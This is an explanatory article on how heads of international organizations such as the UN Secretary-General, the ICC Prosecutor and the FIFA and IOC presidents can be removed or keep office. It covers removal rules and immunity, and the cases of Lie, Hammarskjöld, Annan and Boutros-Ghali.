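# How heads of international organizations have been removed, and how they have stayed

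## Who heads these organizations and how their tenure can end

An international organization is a standing body through which members in many countries act together. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Bank, the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the International Olympic Committee (IOC). Each has a head, the person who leads the organization or one of its main organs, whatever the title. The UN has a Secretary-General, the World Health Organization a Director-General, and the World Bank and the world football federation FIFA each have a President. The ICC tries people for war crimes and genocide, and its Prosecutor, who runs an office independent of the judges, is also a head. Most heads leave when their terms run out. Some have been forced out earlier, after a vote, a scandal, an arrest or a great power's refusal to deal with them. Others faced similar pressure and stayed.

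*Executive Heads*, a book chapter on these leaders, places the head of an international organization in a "curious limbo" because he or she may lead tens of thousands of staff and manage billions of dollars, while the member states keep tight control of the powers and the money.

### Members, boards and secretariats

States create an intergovernmental organization by treaty and are its members. People or clubs found a private association under the law of one country and are its members. In both, every member sits in a plenary body: the General Assembly at the UN, the Assembly of States Parties at the ICC, the Congress at FIFA, the Session at the IOC. Plenary bodies meet rarely, often once a year, so a smaller governing board supervises the organization's head between meetings. How closely boards supervise varies widely. The World Economic Forum's *Effective Leadership in International Organizations*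 (2015), a study of 11 organizations, found that some boards met weekly and went through operational business, while others met only several times a year. The head runs the secretariat, which is the permanent staff below the board.

Voting power also varies by organization. Each member has one vote in the UN General Assembly and the FIFA Congress. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, use weighted voting, in which a country's votes increase with its capital contribution.

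How a head is chosen determines who can discipline them. *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations System* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009), a review by the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, describes two arrangements. Member states elect the Secretary-General and the heads of the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. The Secretary-General appoints most heads of UN funds and programmes, such as the UN Development Programme, and they answer to the Secretary-General as ordinary staff members under the staff rules. An elected head answers only to the membership, and often chairs its meetings. The FIFA President presides over the Congress and the Council, and the World Bank President over the Executive Directors, the board that can end the presidency.

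### Immunity

An organization's legal form matters most when police or prosecutors investigate its officials. Treaties give intergovernmental organizations and their officials immunity, which is protection from national courts. Under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, national courts cannot try officials for what they say or do in their official capacity. The Secretary-General also has a diplomat's wider protection, and only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's immunity. *Composition and Administration of the Court*, a part of the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, similarly gives the Prosecutor the immunities of a head of a diplomatic mission when on Court business. After the term ends, immunity continues for official words and acts. An absolute majority of the judges can waive the Prosecutor's immunity.

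Legal immunity is meant to stop a government from using its own courts to pressure an organization. It does not cover everything a head does in private life. In 2011, for example, New York police arrested the IMF's Managing Director.

Private associations have no such treaty. The IOC (2026) describes itself as a private, not-for-profit organization in the form of a Swiss law association, and FIFA has the same legal form. The Swiss government recognizes the IOC under an agreement of 2000, but criminal courts can still try its officials. A prosecutor who suspects the head of a Swiss association of fraud can open a case without requesting a waiver.

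National courts can also protect a head, or a minority of members. Under the Swiss Civil Code, a member of an association who did not consent to a resolution can challenge it in court. A dismissed head of an intergovernmental organization generally cannot sue the organization in a national court, because the organization is immune. The head's remaining option is an administrative tribunal, a court that hears employment disputes between international organizations and their officials. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization, for example, awarded damages to a head whom the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had dismissed before his term ended.

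### Eight ways to leave

Heads of international organizations usually leave when their terms expire. Terms range from four years for the FIFA President, who may serve up to three, to nine years for the ICC Prosecutor, who may serve only one. The IOC elects its President for eight years and can add four more. The IMF's Managing Director has a five-year contract, which the Executive Board may renew at its discretion under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*.

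Where a term is renewable, members can end a head's tenure by letting the term expire. Non-renewal needs no charge, hearing or removal rule, and the head's supporters must put together a new majority to prevent it. At the UN, the General Assembly accepted in a 1946 resolution, which Zahran and colleagues reprint, that the rules for appointing a Secretary-General also apply to renewal. Any one of the five permanent members of the Security Council can therefore veto a second term, even if it could never win a vote to dismiss the Secretary-General.

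A head can also resign, and outsiders can seldom tell from the resignation letter how free the choice was. In a negotiated exit, the head resigns on terms agreed with those who could otherwise vote to remove them. The terms cover the date, the money and perhaps a statement about the allegations. Such an exit spares the members a public fight and the head a formal finding. The money is easier to settle when the contract already covers it. Zahran and colleagues found that the IMF and the World Bank had written termination allowances into their heads' terms of appointment, while elsewhere the conditions of termination were often ad hoc and their legal basis unclear.

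If no bargain is reached, there may be a vote. Removal for cause ends a tenure early on a finding of specified misconduct or incapacity, while no-confidence removal requires only that the voters no longer want the head in office. A head facing removal for cause has more to lose, because the finding stays on their record, but also has a specific allegation to contest. The ICC Prosecutor has a right to present evidence and make submissions before a vote on removal. The World Bank's founding treaty gives its President no comparable right, and it is hard to see what such a hearing would address, since the directors need no reason to remove the President.

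The remaining ways a head's tenure can end are incapacity and death. The Rome Statute makes inability to do the job a ground for removal. At the IOC and FIFA, the longest-serving vice-president takes over, without a vote on the old head, until the members can elect a new one. Death requires only a successor, as at the UN when Dag Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in 1961.

### The written rules

How a removal rule works depends on who may start the process and on what grounds, who investigates, what majority decides, and who reviews the result.

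The power to start a removal can matter more than the majority needed to complete it. Under FIFA's statutes (2024), one-fifth of the 211 member associations (43) can force an extraordinary Congress within three months and set its agenda. At the IOC, one-third of the members can force an extraordinary Session, but under the IOC's *Olympic Charter* (2024) the Session can expel a member only if the Executive Board, which the President chairs, proposes it.

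Organizations also differ in how they calculate a majority. The ICC requires an absolute majority of all states parties, while FIFA counts only valid votes cast. At the ICC, an abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against removing the Prosecutor. Removal requires 63 votes from the 125 members, and 82 voted for it in July 2026, according to *ICC State Parties Remove the Top Prosecutor Over Sexual Misconduct Allegations* (Plachta, 2026).

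| Head | Text | Who may start it | Grounds | Who decides, and by what majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | UN Charter, Art. 97 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| OPCW Director-General | Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VIII | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ICC Prosecutor | Rome Statute, Art. 46 | Not in the article | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job | Assembly of States Parties: absolute majority of all states parties, secret ballot |
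| World Bank President | Articles of Agreement, Art. V(5) | Not specified | None needed | Executive Directors: majority of weighted votes cast |
| IMF Managing Director | Articles of Agreement, Art. XII(4) | Not specified | None needed | Executive Board: majority of weighted votes cast |
| European Commission, as a whole | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Art. 234 | Members of the European Parliament | None needed | Parliament: two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members, open vote |
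| One member of the Commission, including its President | Same treaty, Art. 247 | The member governments in the Council, or the Commission | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions of office | EU Court of Justice |
| FIFA President | FIFA Statutes, Arts 25, 28 and 30 | The Council or a member association | None stated | Congress: more than half of valid votes cast |
| IOC President | Olympic Charter, Rules 16, 18 and 20 | Executive Board, for expulsion as a member | No rule for the presidency; expulsion for a broken oath, harm to the IOC's interests or unworthy conduct | Session: two-thirds of votes cast |

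The World Bank and the IMF have the shortest removal rules. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* state that the President "shall cease to hold office when the Executive Directors so decide". Central Banking's *IMF could remove Strauss-Kahn from post if required* quotes a near-identical sentence for the IMF's Managing Director. The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* puts the formal requirement for appointment at a majority of at least 50% among the directors. A coalition big enough to appoint is therefore about big enough to dismiss, and it can do so at any time.

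FIFA's Congress holds elections by secret ballot but takes every other decision by show of hands or electronic count. On a plain reading, delegates would therefore vote openly on whether to dismiss a President, with that President chairing the meeting. An association that depends on FIFA's development grants might hesitate to vote for dismissal under those conditions.

The IOC has no specific rule for dismissing its President. The President must be a member, so expulsion would presumably end the presidency too. Swiss law may give members another route, because the Civil Code allows an association's general meeting to dismiss its officers, and to do so regardless of its statutes where there is serious cause. The Charter changes the Session accepted in June 2026 concerned political neutrality and the sports programme, according to Reuters' *IOC accepts charter change on sports neutrality and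 sports programme* (2026).

Zahran and colleagues asserted that the Security Council and the General Assembly can end a UN Secretary-General's mandate, but cited no article of the Charter to support this.

The written rules were least developed on investigation. Zahran and colleagues found that in many organizations in 2009, the staff rules did not apply to the head or applied only in part. Procedures for handling an allegation against the head existed only in exceptional cases, because the head, as chief administrative officer, made the final decision in any misconduct case, even as the accused. The rules on gifts had a smaller version of this problem. Staff needed the head's approval to accept a gift, so a head who received one ruled on it alone. Most organizations could end a head's mandate for serious misconduct but lacked a way to find out whether any had happened. The inspectors proposed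 that an ethics or oversight office, or their own unit, should investigate and report directly to the member states.

### Whom a head answers to

None of these rules gives a vote to the people an organization is supposed to serve. Refugees do not vote on the High Commissioner for Refugees, and victims of war crimes do not vote on the ICC Prosecutor. At the World Bank, the countries with the most capital have the most votes, and they are not the ones that borrow to build clinics. Zahran and colleagues write that heads are fully accountable to "their main stakeholders, the Member States". In an August 2026 statement defending its President, FIFA (2026) likewise based his mandate on the member associations, not on players or supporters.

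Existing members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) choose new ones from those the Executive Board proposes. Members represent the IOC in their countries and may not take instructions from governments. The IOC can have up to 115 members, of whom up to 15 can be active athletes.

Partial exceptions are the EU, whose citizens elect the Parliament that can remove the Commission, and the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit beside governments on the board. Elsewhere the public depends on states, shareholders, federations or fellow members to use the removal power on its behalf. They may do so when their interests coincide with the public's, but they may also dismiss a head for doing the job too well, or keep a bad one who is useful to them.

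The oldest argument about these offices is that a prosecutor or a weapons inspector is worth having only if he or she can displease powerful governments. If those governments can dismiss the head of an organization at will, they hardly need to, because the head will avoid displeasing them. The hope of another term may have the same effect. At the 1998 conference that drafted the Rome Statute, according to a United Nations record, Italy's delegate argued against renewable terms for judges because a judge's wish to stay on might influence decisions. The drafters gave judges and the Prosecutor a single nine-year term, with a salary that the states cannot cut during that term.

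The same facts also support a case against secure tenure. A head with immunity abroad, no superior within the organization and no investigator with authority over the office can do a lot of harm in nine years, especially to staff. The World Economic Forum study called for both leaders free from undue influence and strong accountability mechanisms, but acknowledged that heads rely on money from the states that select them. It also reports difficulty finding any measure of how well an organization resists capture by a powerful state, so it is hard to check whether secure tenure provides the independence it is meant to.

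Security of tenure and accountability do not always conflict. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, lists an organization's failure to act promptly against misconduct among the practices that erode its independence. This seems right, because a state that wants to disregard immunity has a better excuse when the organization protects wrongdoers. Cases are harder when a credible complaint coincides with a political motive. Governments that dislike a head's decisions have good reason to welcome an allegation, and a guilty head can benefit from claiming persecution. Laucci (2026), a defence counsel at the ICC, argued that removing the Prosecutor amid sanctions and state withdrawals raised legitimate concern for the Court's independence. That may be so even if the misconduct was real, and a secret ballot leaves no record of whether each state voted because of the misconduct or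 for political reasons.

One remedy is to have one group establish the facts and another vote on removal. The Rome Statute does this for judges, whom the states can remove only by a two-thirds majority, and only after two-thirds of the other judges have recommended it. But a bare majority of the states can remove the Prosecutor, the official most likely to anger a government, without any such recommendation.

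## The UN Secretary-General: an office without a removal procedure

The UN Charter covers the appointment of the Secretary-General in one article of three sentences. Under Article 97, the Secretary-General is to be "appointed by the General Assembly upon the recommendation of the Security Council" and is "the chief administrative officer of the Organization". The Charter sets no length of term, no grounds or procedure for removal, no test of incapacity and no rule on who takes over if the office falls vacant.

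The UN Charter has a rule for appointing the Secretary-General but none for removing one, though its drafters included removal rules elsewhere. Article 6 allows the General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, to expel a member state that persistently violates the Charter's principles. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, which forms part of the Charter, allows the judges to dismiss a colleague if all the others agree that he or she no longer meets the conditions of office.

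### What the founders settled instead

Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, the League's Council appointed the Secretary-General with the approval of a majority of the Assembly. The article setting out this procedure, reprinted in *Mr. Hammarskjold, the Charter Law and the Future Role* (Stein, 1962), also has no provision for dismissal.

In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to discuss a successor to the League. According to Barnes (2019), in *Chief Administrator or Political 'Moderator'?*, they reached the Secretary-General only on the fifteenth day and had just one small difficulty, the method of appointment. The Soviet delegation proposed that the Security Council choose a candidate and the Assembly then vote. Britain backed the idea and the Americans accepted it. The four powers' published proposals,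 which Stein also reprints, had the Assembly elect the Secretary-General "for such term and under such conditions as are specified in the Charter". So at that stage they expected the Charter to contain the details, which could easily have included a rule on dismissal.

The details disappeared at the San Francisco conference of 1945, where fifty nations completed the Charter. Delegates mostly argued about who should elect the Secretary-General and whether to elect deputies as well. They kept the Security Council in the election and rejected a three-year term as too short to protect the Secretary-General's independence. They also rejected elected deputies, who they thought would weaken the Secretary-General's authority and lead to great-power domination of the Secretariat (Nayar 1974, *Dag Hammarskjold and U Thant*).

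In 1950 the Assembly debated whether to keep the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, in office after the Council had failed to agree on a recommendation. The United Nations' *Article 97*, an official study of practice under the article, reports that supporters of the extension argued that the San Francisco delegates had left out the term of office so that a veto could not prevent a re-election. These governments gave this explanation five years after the conference, when it supported their case. If that was the delegates' purpose, the Assembly had defeated it within a year of the conference by applying the appointment rules to renewals.

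The rule on renewals was part of resolution 11(I) of January 1946, which filled in much of what the Charter lacked. The Assembly gave the first Secretary-General a five-year term, renewable for five more, and left itself and the Council free to change the term for later holders. It asked the Council to nominate only one candidate, and both bodies to discuss the choice in private and vote by secret ballot. It set a net salary of $20,000, an equal allowance for entertaining and other representation costs, and a furnished house. It also asked governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General, at least at first, any post in which his confidential knowledge could embarrass other members.

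The Assembly decided nothing about dismissal. The closest it came was a separate resolution on the pension, which promised the first Secretary-General half his net salary for life provided he completed his term. On a plain reading, he would lose the pension if he left early for any reason, so the resolution gave him a motive to stay but created no way to remove him.

### Is there an implied power to dismiss?

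Lawyers often presume that whoever can appoint an official can also dismiss them, unless a rule provides otherwise. If that presumption holds here, Article 97 already contains a removal procedure, under which the Council recommends dismissal and the Assembly decides. Zahran and colleagues may have had this in mind when they asserted that the two bodies can end a mandate. The Soviet Union acted on a similar idea in 1961, when it asked the Council to call for a Secretary-General's dismissal.

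The supporters of Lie's extension had supplied part of the reasoning a decade earlier, when they argued that the Assembly's power to appoint included the right to change the tenure and conditions of the appointment. They wanted to lengthen a term, and nothing suggests they were thinking of dismissals, but a power to change a term would seem to cover shortening it too.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has accepted that the organization has some powers the Charter does not mention. *World Court and United Nations Charter*, a 1962 article in the Duke Law Journal, collects the rulings. In 1949 the Court found that the UN could claim compensation from a state for injury to one of its agents, because it has powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". In 1954 the Court held that the General Assembly could create a tribunal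 for staff disputes, which the Charter does not mention, and was bound by the tribunal's awards. It rejected the objection that the tribunal would intrude on the Secretary-General's field.

A power of dismissal is hard to call essential, because the UN has never dismissed a Secretary-General and has kept working. The argument is much stronger when the holder cannot do the job at all. If a Secretary-General fell into a coma with four years of the term left, the organization could hardly wait, and a court applying the 1949 test would probably find that someone must be able to declare the office vacant. Proven bribery makes a somewhat weaker case, because the holder could still sign documents and direct staff. Ordinary loss of confidence makes a weaker case still, because states dislike many of a Secretary-General's decisions and the organization can carry out its duties anyway.

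Opponents of an implied power to dismiss the Secretary-General can argue that the Charter's silence may be deliberate, since the drafters did provide for expelling states and dismissing judges. I find this less decisive than it looks, because the drafters also left out the term of office, and nobody concludes that a Secretary-General serves for life.

The stronger objection rests on Article 100. The text, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 100*, bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government and makes them "responsible only to the Organization". Member states promise not to try to influence them. A Secretary-General who could lose the job over one unwelcome decision would in effect be taking instructions. Nayar quotes Dag Hammarskjöld, who succeeded Lie in 1953, as arguing that the permanent members must agree on the appointment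 so that the Secretary-General stands, as far as possible, above the conflicts that split the Council and the Assembly. Dismissing a Secretary-General because of one of those conflicts would defeat that purpose.

But the Secretary-General is responsible to the Organization, which acts through its Council and Assembly, so a joint decision of the two is hard to describe as an instruction from outside. Article 100 therefore seems to restrict the reasons for a dismissal more than the power to dismiss. Dismissing a Secretary-General for refusing to help a government's ally would violate it, but dismissal for taking bribes would not. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization later relied on the independence of international officials when it ruled for José Bustani, the dismissed head of the chemical weapons organization.

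Early scholars of the office argued mostly about how political it was. Stein lists Stephen Schwebel, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, among those who read its political powers broadly, and cites the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen on the other side. Schwebel criticized Kelsen's reading in print. Their dispute bears on removal because an official who can bring threats to peace before the Council on his own initiative, as Article 99 allows, needs more protection from its members than a chief administrator, who resembles any other manager whom a board can replace.

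Chesterman and Franck (2006) argue in *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office* that because the Charter has no rule on term or reappointment, candidates can largely negotiate these matters with the Council and the Assembly. They would like a candidate to rule out a second term before taking office, perhaps in return for a first term longer than five years. The two bodies could probably create a dismissal procedure the same way, by writing one into the terms of the next appointment for the candidate to accept along with the job.

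The most defensible reading of the UN Charter, which has no removal clause, is that the Security Council and the General Assembly can together remove a Secretary-General for incapacity or serious misconduct, but have a much weaker claim to do so over policy. No court has ruled on the question.

### The votes it would take

If dismissal follows the same route as appointment, it starts with a recommendation from the fifteen-member Security Council. The recommendation needs nine votes in favour, so any seven members can block it by withholding their votes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it by voting against it, but an abstention does not count as a veto.

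The Assembly then needs a majority of the members present and voting, which is 97 if all 193 states vote. Abstentions lower this number, so 77 votes are enough if 40 states abstain. The 1946 resolution also allows the Assembly to demand a two-thirds majority for an appointment. If it did the same for a dismissal, it would need 129 votes with every state voting.

| Decision | Security Council | General Assembly, if all 193 vote | Can one permanent member block it? |
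|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment or renewal | 9 of 15, no veto | 97 | Yes |
| Dismissal by the same route | 9 of 15, no veto | 97 | Yes |
| Dismissal by the Assembly alone, simple majority | No vote | 97 | No |
| Dismissal by the Assembly alone, two-thirds majority | No vote | 129 | No |

A Secretary-General with one loyal permanent member is therefore safe from removal until the term ends. But any permanent member can veto a second term, as the United States did to Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. A Secretary-General who wants a second term has to stay acceptable to all five, a constraint that no longer applies to one who is already serving a second term and doesn't expect a third.

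If the Assembly can act alone, each permanent member would have only one vote among 193. A majority made up entirely of smaller states could dismiss a Secretary-General whom all five permanent members wanted to keep.

The International Court of Justice came close to the question in 1950, in an opinion on the admission of new member states. Under the Charter, the Assembly admits states upon the recommendation of the Council, and the wording is almost the same for appointing a Secretary-General. The Court concluded that the Assembly could not admit a state without a recommendation, because that would almost nullify the Council's role. One dissenter, Judge Alvarez, thought that the Assembly could decide whether a permanent member had abused its veto and, if so, admit the state anyway.

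*World Court and United Nations Charter* takes a position closer to the dissent. It argues that the Assembly could probably elect a Secretary-General if the Council were deadlocked. It bases this on the Court's record of reading the Charter in ways that make it work, and on the Assembly's claim since November 1950 that it may act on threats to peace when a veto blocks the Council. A general trend is weak support for this conclusion, since the Court had decided the opposite on nearly identical wording.

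The case for letting the Assembly dismiss a Secretary-General alone is stronger than the case for letting it appoint one alone, because the Council would still choose the successor. But the Council's role would shrink, since the Assembly could undo its choice a month after making the appointment. The 1946 resolution is a further obstacle, because it gives both bodies the freedom to change the term of "future Secretaries-General". In 1950, one delegate accepted that the Assembly could amend the rules on the term but denied that it could apply the change to an appointment already made.

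Even if the Assembly lawfully dismissed a Secretary-General on its own, it might end up worse off. It would still need the Council's recommendation to appoint a replacement, and a permanent member that had opposed the dismissal could veto every candidate, leaving the office vacant.

### Hammarskjöld and the three-person proposal

The first open demand that a Secretary-General leave mid-term grew out of the UN's intervention in the Congo. The country became independent in June 1960, and mutiny and secession soon followed. The UN sent a force under Hammarskjöld's direction, and the Soviet Union accused him of using it against the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and in favour of Western interests. Most governments disagreed, or at least were unwilling to endorse the accusation openly. On 20 September the General Assembly voted 70 to none, with 11 abstentions, to ask Hammarskjöld to continue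 taking vigorous action.

Three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the Assembly abolishing the office of Secretary-General and replacing it with a "collective executive body" of three people, one each for the Western powers, the socialist states and the neutral countries. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. Because Khrushchev wanted the three to act by agreement, any bloc could have stopped the Secretariat from carrying out a decision that the bloc opposed. The Soviet Union could already veto Security Council decisions, and the plan would have let it block their implementation too.

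Hammarskjöld replied on 26 September that "this is a question not of a man but of an institution". He said he would rather see the office break by holding to the principle of independence than drift by compromising. On 3 October Khrushchev demanded that he resign, and Hammarskjöld answered the same day. He acknowledged that losing a great power's trust might seem a strong reason to go. But the Soviet Union could veto any successor and had made clear that it would not agree to another single Secretary-General, so his resignation would leave the UN with the three-person body or with nobody in the office. He said he would stay for as long as the smaller states wished him to. Much of the Assembly stood and applauded.

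Khrushchev could not impose the plan by vote. Article 97 provides for one Secretary-General, and amending the Charter requires the support of two-thirds of member states and ratification by all five permanent members. The United States, Britain and France could each have blocked the change. A milder version, with equal numbers of staff from the three groups of states, came up in a 1961 review of the Secretariat. Hammarskjöld objected that it was contrary to the Charter and that many governments might not want to be labelled as members of one of the groups.

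After the news of Lumumba's murder in February 1961, the Soviet Union again demanded Hammarskjöld's resignation and submitted a draft resolution to the Security Council. Security Council Report's *S/4706* records that the draft called for his dismissal. The United Nations' *Security Council 942nd Meeting on Congo* (2019), a catalogue record of the film of the meeting, gives the result of the 20 February vote as 1 in favour, 8 against and 2 abstentions. The Council then had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes to pass. Because the draft fell so far short, no Western government had to rely on its veto, and the Council did not have to decide whether it had the power to dismiss a Secretary-General.

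At the same meeting, the Council adopted another resolution, by 9 votes to none, which allowed force in the Congo as a last resort to prevent civil war. The resolution urged "the United Nations" to act and did not assign the task to the Secretary-General, which perhaps made it easier for the Soviet Union to abstain. In April, before the Assembly passed a resolution on the Congo, it voted separately on whether to keep the words "by the Secretary-General". According to Stein, delegates treated this as a vote of confidence. They kept the words by 83 votes to 11, with 5 abstentions.

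Hammarskjöld was still in office when he died in September 1961. His death gave the Soviet Union the opening he had refused to give it, because it could veto any successor. After some six weeks of negotiation, it settled for a single successor. The UN Security Council's *Official communiqué* (1961) records a unanimous recommendation on 3 November of U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, as acting Secretary-General until Hammarskjöld's term ended in April 1963. Thant had essentially the same powers as Hammarskjöld. Later that month the Council authorized him, as "the Secretary-General", to use force in the Congo.

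Hammarskjöld kept his post with the support of most member states, but the dispute lost him the cooperation of a great power for the last year of his life. It might also have kept him from a third term, had he wanted one.

### Annan and the oil-for-food programme

Kofi Annan, Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006, faced accusations about his own conduct and management. They concerned the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq, then under UN sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil between 1996 and 2003. After the American-led invasion of 2003, reports emerged that Saddam Hussein's government had collected bribes from the companies it dealt with, and that a UN official might have profited too.

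Annan also had a family connection to Cotecna, a Swiss company the UN had hired in 1998 to inspect goods entering Iraq. His son Kojo had worked for the company, which kept paying him for years after he left.

In April 2004 Annan appointed an independent committee to investigate, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously. The arrangement was awkward because Annan had chosen the people who would judge him, but the UN had no standing body with authority to investigate a Secretary-General.

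Calls for Annan's resignation began before the findings were published. On 1 December 2004 Norm Coleman, a Republican senator whose subcommittee was running its own inquiry, argued in the Wall Street Journal that Annan should resign because the fraud had happened while he was in charge. Other members of Congress joined him. President George W. Bush at first declined to express support for Annan. A week later the General Assembly gave Annan a standing ovation, and the American ambassador, John Danforth, then announced that the United States had confidence in him and was not seeking his resignation.

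Volcker's committee reported in stages during 2005. In February it found that Benon Sevan, the programme's director, had a serious conflict of interest because he had asked Iraq to allocate oil to a trading company. In March it reported that it had found no evidence that Annan had influenced the choice of Cotecna, and not enough evidence to show that he had known of the company's bid. But it faulted his response in January 1999, when the press reported his son's connection to the company. Annan had asked a senior subordinate to look into the matter, who cleared it within about a day. The committee concluded that Annan should have referred it to an independent investigator. Anyone he asked inside the Secretariat would have worked for him, and Zahran and colleagues later found the same problem across the UN system.

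When a journalist asked that day whether he would resign, Annan answered "Hell, no". He called the report an exoneration, which was too generous. Mark Pieth, one of the committee's three members, publicly rejected the word, and two of the committee's investigators resigned, reportedly because they thought the report too soft on Annan.

The committee criticized management more harshly in its September report. It blamed Annan and his deputy, Louise Fréchette, for failing to supervise the programme or act on signs of corruption. It also blamed the Security Council, whose members had designed the programme, reviewed its contracts and tolerated oil smuggling outside it. In October the committee estimated that Iraq had illicitly received about $1.8 billion from surcharges and kickbacks under the programme.

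Annan survived partly because the most important finding, on the Cotecna contract, had gone in his favour, so his critics had to argue from poor management. Most were American legislators, who had no vote at the UN but could threaten its budget. In June 2005 the House of Representatives passed a bill to withhold half of American dues unless the UN reformed, but the Bush administration opposed it. No government asked the Security Council to dismiss him. If the United States had done so, it would have needed nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia or Britain, and most governments had already rallied to Annan.

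Council members also had their own conduct to consider, because a debate on whether Annan should have stopped the abuses would have raised the question of what they had known. Chesterman and Franck consider it defensible to see the scandal as a case in which states held a Secretary-General accountable without giving him matching responsibility. That view is fair for the contracts, which a Council committee reviewed. It is less convincing for the 1999 inquiry into Cotecna, which Annan could have handed to someone independent without any government's permission.

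Annan's critics could not threaten to deny him another term either, because he was already in his second and did not expect a third. He served until his second term ended on 31 December 2006.

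## Ending a tenure by refusing recognition or reappointment

States that cannot dismiss a Secretary-General can refuse to deal with them or refuse them a second term. The Soviet Union did both to Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. The United States needed only a veto to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term in 1996.

### Trygve Lie and the Soviet boycott

Lie, a former Norwegian foreign minister, took office in February 1946 after the Security Council unanimously recommended him. His five-year term ran until 31 January 1951. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Lie backed the UN's military response, and the Soviet Union, North Korea's ally, turned against him.

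American officials expected a veto and planned how to keep Lie in office despite it. In the State Department's *Appointment of the Secretary-General*, a confidential paper of 1950, they conceded that the General Assembly had meant reappointments to need the Security Council's agreement, but argued that nobody had meant a deadlock in the Council to leave the UN without a head. They saw two ways for the Assembly to act alone. It could amend its 1946 resolution and extend Lie's term by two to five years, or it could declare that he would stay in office until the Council agreed on an appointment. The second option departed less from the Charter, but Lie would have served from day to day, which the officials thought "unlikely to result in forthright and courageous executive action".

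In October 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie. The Security Council asked its five permanent members to confer privately and report back by 24 October. They had little room to compromise because the United States had threatened to veto anyone except Lie, according to IANS's *UN may need contingency plan* (2026). The Council then told the General Assembly that it could not agree on a recommendation.

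On 1 November the Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to keep Lie in office for three more years. Its president had suggested a secret ballot because the decision concerned a person. At least one delegation objected, so the delegates voted by show of hands, which made each government's position public.

The official United Nations study of Article 97 records the legal arguments. Lie's supporters said the Assembly was extending an old appointment, not making a new one. The Council had recommended him in 1946 without specifying the length of his term, so in their view the recommendation still stood and the Assembly could extend his term from five years to eight. The Soviet Union and its allies replied that an extension amounted to a reappointment. Egypt, Iraq, Syria and Australia also doubted that the resolution was legal, and abstained.

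The Soviet side had the stronger argument. If the Assembly can extend a term whenever it likes, a permanent member's veto over renewal has no effect, and the 1946 resolution plainly gave the Council a say in renewals. The American officials had seen the problem themselves, writing that under the first plan the Council's only future role would be to recommend a candidate at the start. The supporters' best point was the practical one that somebody had to run the Secretariat in February.

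During the debate, Soviet-bloc delegates warned that their governments would treat the extension as invalid and would not recognize Lie. When his original term ended, the Soviet Union stopped dealing with him and addressed its letters to the Secretariat instead. Lie kept his legal powers and still managed the staff, prepared the budget and signed contracts. But a Secretary-General is also supposed to mediate, and one of the two sides would not talk to him during the Korean War.

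Lie then came under pressure from the United States, which had kept him in office. In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee searched for communists among the UN's American staff. Lie began to dismiss Americans who invoked their constitutional right not to answer questions. Many of his staff thought he was surrendering their independence, while his critics in Washington thought he was moving too slowly. The UN's administrative tribunal later awarded compensation to some of those he dismissed, and their cases led to the International Court of Justice's 1954 ruling on the tribunal.

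Lie resigned on 10 November 1952, almost fifteen months before his extended term was to end. He told the Assembly that someone whom all five permanent members supported might do more for peace than he could. He chose a day when all five foreign ministers were in the Assembly, hoping that they would quickly agree on a successor (Donaldson, 2023, *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*), but they argued for five months.

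Member states largely treated Lie's resignation letter as a statement of intent, and he went on working. The Assembly accepted the resignation only on 7 April 1953, when its president announced that, by taking up the appointment of a successor, the Assembly "therefore accepts the resignation of Mr. Lie". The delegates then appointed Dag Hammarskjöld by 57 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, and he took over three days later.

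In January 1953, after Lie had submitted his resignation but before it was accepted, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans working for the UN. Lie let the Federal Bureau of Investigation into the headquarters to question and fingerprint them. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) presents this as one of the questionable decisions of a "lame duck" period. That may be right, but Lie had begun dismissing staff before he resigned, so he might well have admitted the investigators anyway. Donaldson is more cautious about the cause and says only that Lie's authority was badly compromised by then.

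The boycott's role in ending Lie's tenure is hard to separate from that of the loyalty investigations. Donaldson writes that Lie had lost the support of the permanent members, but this oversimplifies the position of the United States, his chief sponsor in 1950. The case shows that a majority could override a veto and keep a Secretary-General in the post, but could not make a great power work with him.

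Unlike Hammarskjöld in 1960, Lie could resign without putting the office itself at risk, because Moscow was objecting to him personally.

### Boutros-Ghali and the second-term veto

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat and law professor, became UN Secretary-General in January 1992. He quarrelled with the Clinton administration over Somalia, Bosnia and the pace of UN reform. The UN was unpopular in Congress, and the United States owed it more than a billion dollars in dues. In June 1996, with a presidential election five months away, the administration announced that it would oppose a second term for him. It offered him one extra year, and he declined.

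On 19 November 1996 the Security Council voted on a resolution to recommend Boutros Boutros-Ghali for a second term. Fourteen members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed it. France at first opposed Kofi Annan, the American favourite, but gave way, and the Council recommended Annan on 13 December. Boutros-Ghali left office at the end of the month.

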